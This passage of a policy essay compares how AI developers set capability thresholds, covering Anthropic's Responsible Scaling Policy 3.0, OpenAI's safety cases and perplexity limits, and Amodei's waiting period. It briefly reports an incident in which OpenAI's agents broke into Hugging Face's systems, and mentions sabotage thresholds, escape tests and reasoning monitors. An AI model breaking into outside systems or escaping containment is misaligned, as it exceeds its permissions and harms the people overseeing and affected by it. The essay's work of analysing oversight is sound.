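The developer has the same difficulty when new evidence arrives. The 2026 laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no overall benefit. If the developer had assumed that gains on paper carry over to the laboratory, this result could be a reason to raise a limit on written plans. If it had already assumed that they mostly don't, the limit should stay where it is.

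Critics also argue that developers will change a threshold set by convention when it becomes burdensome. Developers have changed thresholds in both directions. Meta made its High level stricter in 2026, while xAI removed its two numerical limits. Outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat if nobody explained the original choice.

A convention isn't necessarily cautious, either. In the 1970s, American food regulators proposed two limits on cancer risk that differed by a factor of 100. At least one of them was probably far from the right level, and nobody could tell which from the numbers alone.

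### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier versions tied each capability level to a fixed set of safeguards and described the safeguards for two levels ahead. The new version specifies them only for the next level. According to GovAI, Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for more advanced levels.

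The old policy already stated most of its capability thresholds in words, so the main change was in what happens when a model crosses one. For AI research, Anthropic removed a threshold stated in words, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and kept the numerical threshold of compressing two years of progress into one year. It also dropped its promise to write, at the lower threshold, an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It now recommends that all developers produce a "strong argument" of this kind at the remaining threshold.

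| Threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic promises regardless of competitors |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 protections |
| High-stakes sabotage, where a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or used | A description of the model's capabilities and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated AI research | Work towards the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap |

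The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company, but that they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that the risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

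The argument about incentives is a persuasive objection to severe consequences, but it doesn't favour judgement over numbers. A company can avoid an unwelcome conclusion more easily when it weighs the evidence itself than when an outside body runs a fixed test. When Anthropic reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold, it made a crossing easier to be honest about but also less important.

Anthropic's old commitments were already conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI describes Anthropic as starting from strong safeguards under that version, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now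 starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's Risk Reports partly replace the fixed consequences. They assess the overall risk and the *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those models could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision relies partly on marginal risk.

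### GovAI's assessment

GovAI's analysts at first disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused, which would have left it behind other developers, or used the exception, which would have encouraged it to claim that each model added little risk. The analysts preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish its reasoning.

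They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have led governments to act, while a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

Argued cases let readers dispute a particular step. If Anthropic writes that a model adds little risk because novices fail at laboratory work, a critic can produce evidence that they don't. But readers can no longer predict what finding would make Anthropic stop, and judging a long report takes more expertise than comparing two numbers. Anthropic also decides what to redact, and an outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

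Zvi doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic already writes one document to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its own policy separate. A numerical threshold is harder to satisfy with careful wording, although a company can still choose an easy test.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could easily have made two further commitments: to set a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, and to require board approval for any model above a certain capability. The staffing figure would be set by convention, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic met it without needing a model of harm.

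### Warning levels below the threshold

Judgement causes a particular problem for thresholds that describe the final stage of a danger, such as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Assessors need evidence about the whole path to a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, and they can't ethically test that path. They can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to just one step where the evidence is missing, so honest assessors will tend to find that models haven't crossed the threshold.

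One proposed remedy is to keep these thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would concern a single obstacle and be triggered by something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would decide in advance what action each result requires.

Suppose a path to harm has five obstacles, and tests show that a model substantially reduces three of them. A threshold for the complete path would trigger no action, because two obstacles remain. A system of warning levels might instead trigger an expert review when the model reduces one obstacle, a controlled trial when it reduces two, and tighter access to the model when it reduces three.

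Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 additional protections even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, so developers already act before a model crosses a threshold. Warning levels would turn such choices into commitments that outsiders could anticipate. Meta's cyber test works similarly. If a model scores 75% on simple challenges, Meta holds it back until the company has run harder tests.

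Each warning level would need its own trigger, so this approach requires more triggers set by convention. That is acceptable when crossing a level leads only to more testing, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is harder to defend when crossing a level restricts who can use the model. Dividing the path into obstacles could also miss a model that helps someone avoid them altogether.

### OpenAI's rewrite and safety cases

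OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December and was still using the Critical rating in November.

Critics of thresholds set by convention predict that companies will rewrite them just as models reach them. A careful company might also do this, because the people who wrote the thresholds had never seen such models. OpenAI could help readers judge why it made its changes by listing every threshold that moved, in which direction, and the reason.

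Meanwhile, OpenAI has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI does not assume that the model will behave well. It considers training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. Testers don't need to know how many deaths an escape would cause to check whether a model gets out, so containment is easier to argue for than an acceptable level of uplift.

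A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the next stage is safe before a model can move to it. Under a capability threshold, a model normally proceeds unless tests show that it is too capable. But someone still has to decide when the safety case is good enough, and OpenAI makes that decision internally.

OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training when it needed more time to meet its standards. So a company can accept a costly delay without a numerical trigger. However, these decisions followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The decisions therefore show little about how the same process would work without recent public pressure.

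### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the correct tokens in a test set of *N* tokens had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

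log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score zero. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that was not in their training data. The second column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

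| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

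Pachocki matched these scores to abilities after seeing what the models could do, and he says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extrapolating recent progress. It is 0.06 to 0.08 below the score of the model that excelled at mathematics, and GPT-4 scored 0.08 below GPT-3.5, so he expects surprises after roughly one more step of that size. By the time anyone first uses such models, he wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate them and to have tested the safety cases for them.

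None of these values is tied to an estimate of harm. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example with a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

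Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs, whether people or AI systems made the improvements. But it misses most of what happens after pre-training. Reasoning before answering greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal.

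Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft could report a score for its MAI-2 Base model (0.819) that is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text, which would correct for the difference in tokens but still require shared test data.

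Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 22% if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to correspond to large gains in intelligence, so a slightly lower limit could be much less strict.

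OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, places the proposal within a broader call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test should be whether they can still monitor their models. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations and says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It gives no value for any limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

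### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's post, set out five principles for legislation. One would let regulators block the training or use of a model that passes set limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

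His most specific number is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He compares it to a "control rod" that keeps the loop of AI improving AI from accelerating out of control, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* in the Hindustan Times. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* describes the figure as a starting point that an agency could extend considerably. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

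The reported reasoning concerns the speed of the loop, not the amount of harm. Still, a waiting period has an effect that anyone can calculate. If each generation has to help build the next, the wait alone limits how many generations can follow one another in a year:

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

A regulator could base the waiting period on how long safeguards take to prepare. If developers need 90 days to prepare them for each generation, a 90-day wait gives them enough time however fast research becomes. This would justify the number without an estimate of deaths or damage, but only if developers used the time for safety work.

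### What would make a convention defensible

A developer can explain a threshold it can't derive. Anthropic chose its sixfold safety buffer by judgement, but it explained what the buffer was for, so outsiders could work out that the buffer would be too small once the company tested half as often.

The developer should also say which mistake it would rather make. Suppose testers believe that a model becomes dangerous somewhere between scores of 40 and 80, with every score equally likely. They can set the threshold so that the chance of danger beginning below it is:

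cost of a point too low / (cost of a point too low + cost of a point too high)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold belongs in the middle of the range. If setting it too high is worse, because the developer would then release dangerous models without safeguards, it should be lower:

| Cost of a point too high, compared with a point too low | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 60 |
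| 3 times | 50 |
| 9 times | 44 |
| 19 times | 42 |

The developer needs only a rough ratio of costs to set the threshold, which changes little once the ratio is large. Critics who disagree with a threshold of 44 can say whether they dispute the range or the ratio.

A review date matters because the evidence goes out of date quickly. The rule should also state what happens if nobody completes the review. For example, a compute threshold could fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace with better algorithms, unless the regulator decided otherwise. Companies would then have a reason to supply evidence for the review instead of delaying the process.

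Finally, the developer should publish each model's result, whether it crossed the threshold, and what the company did next. OpenAI's list of perplexity scores since GPT-3.5 is a start, but it pairs the scores with abilities. If developers added known misuse, serious incidents and the results of uplift trials for each model, researchers could begin to test whether a worse score on the chosen measure goes with more harm.
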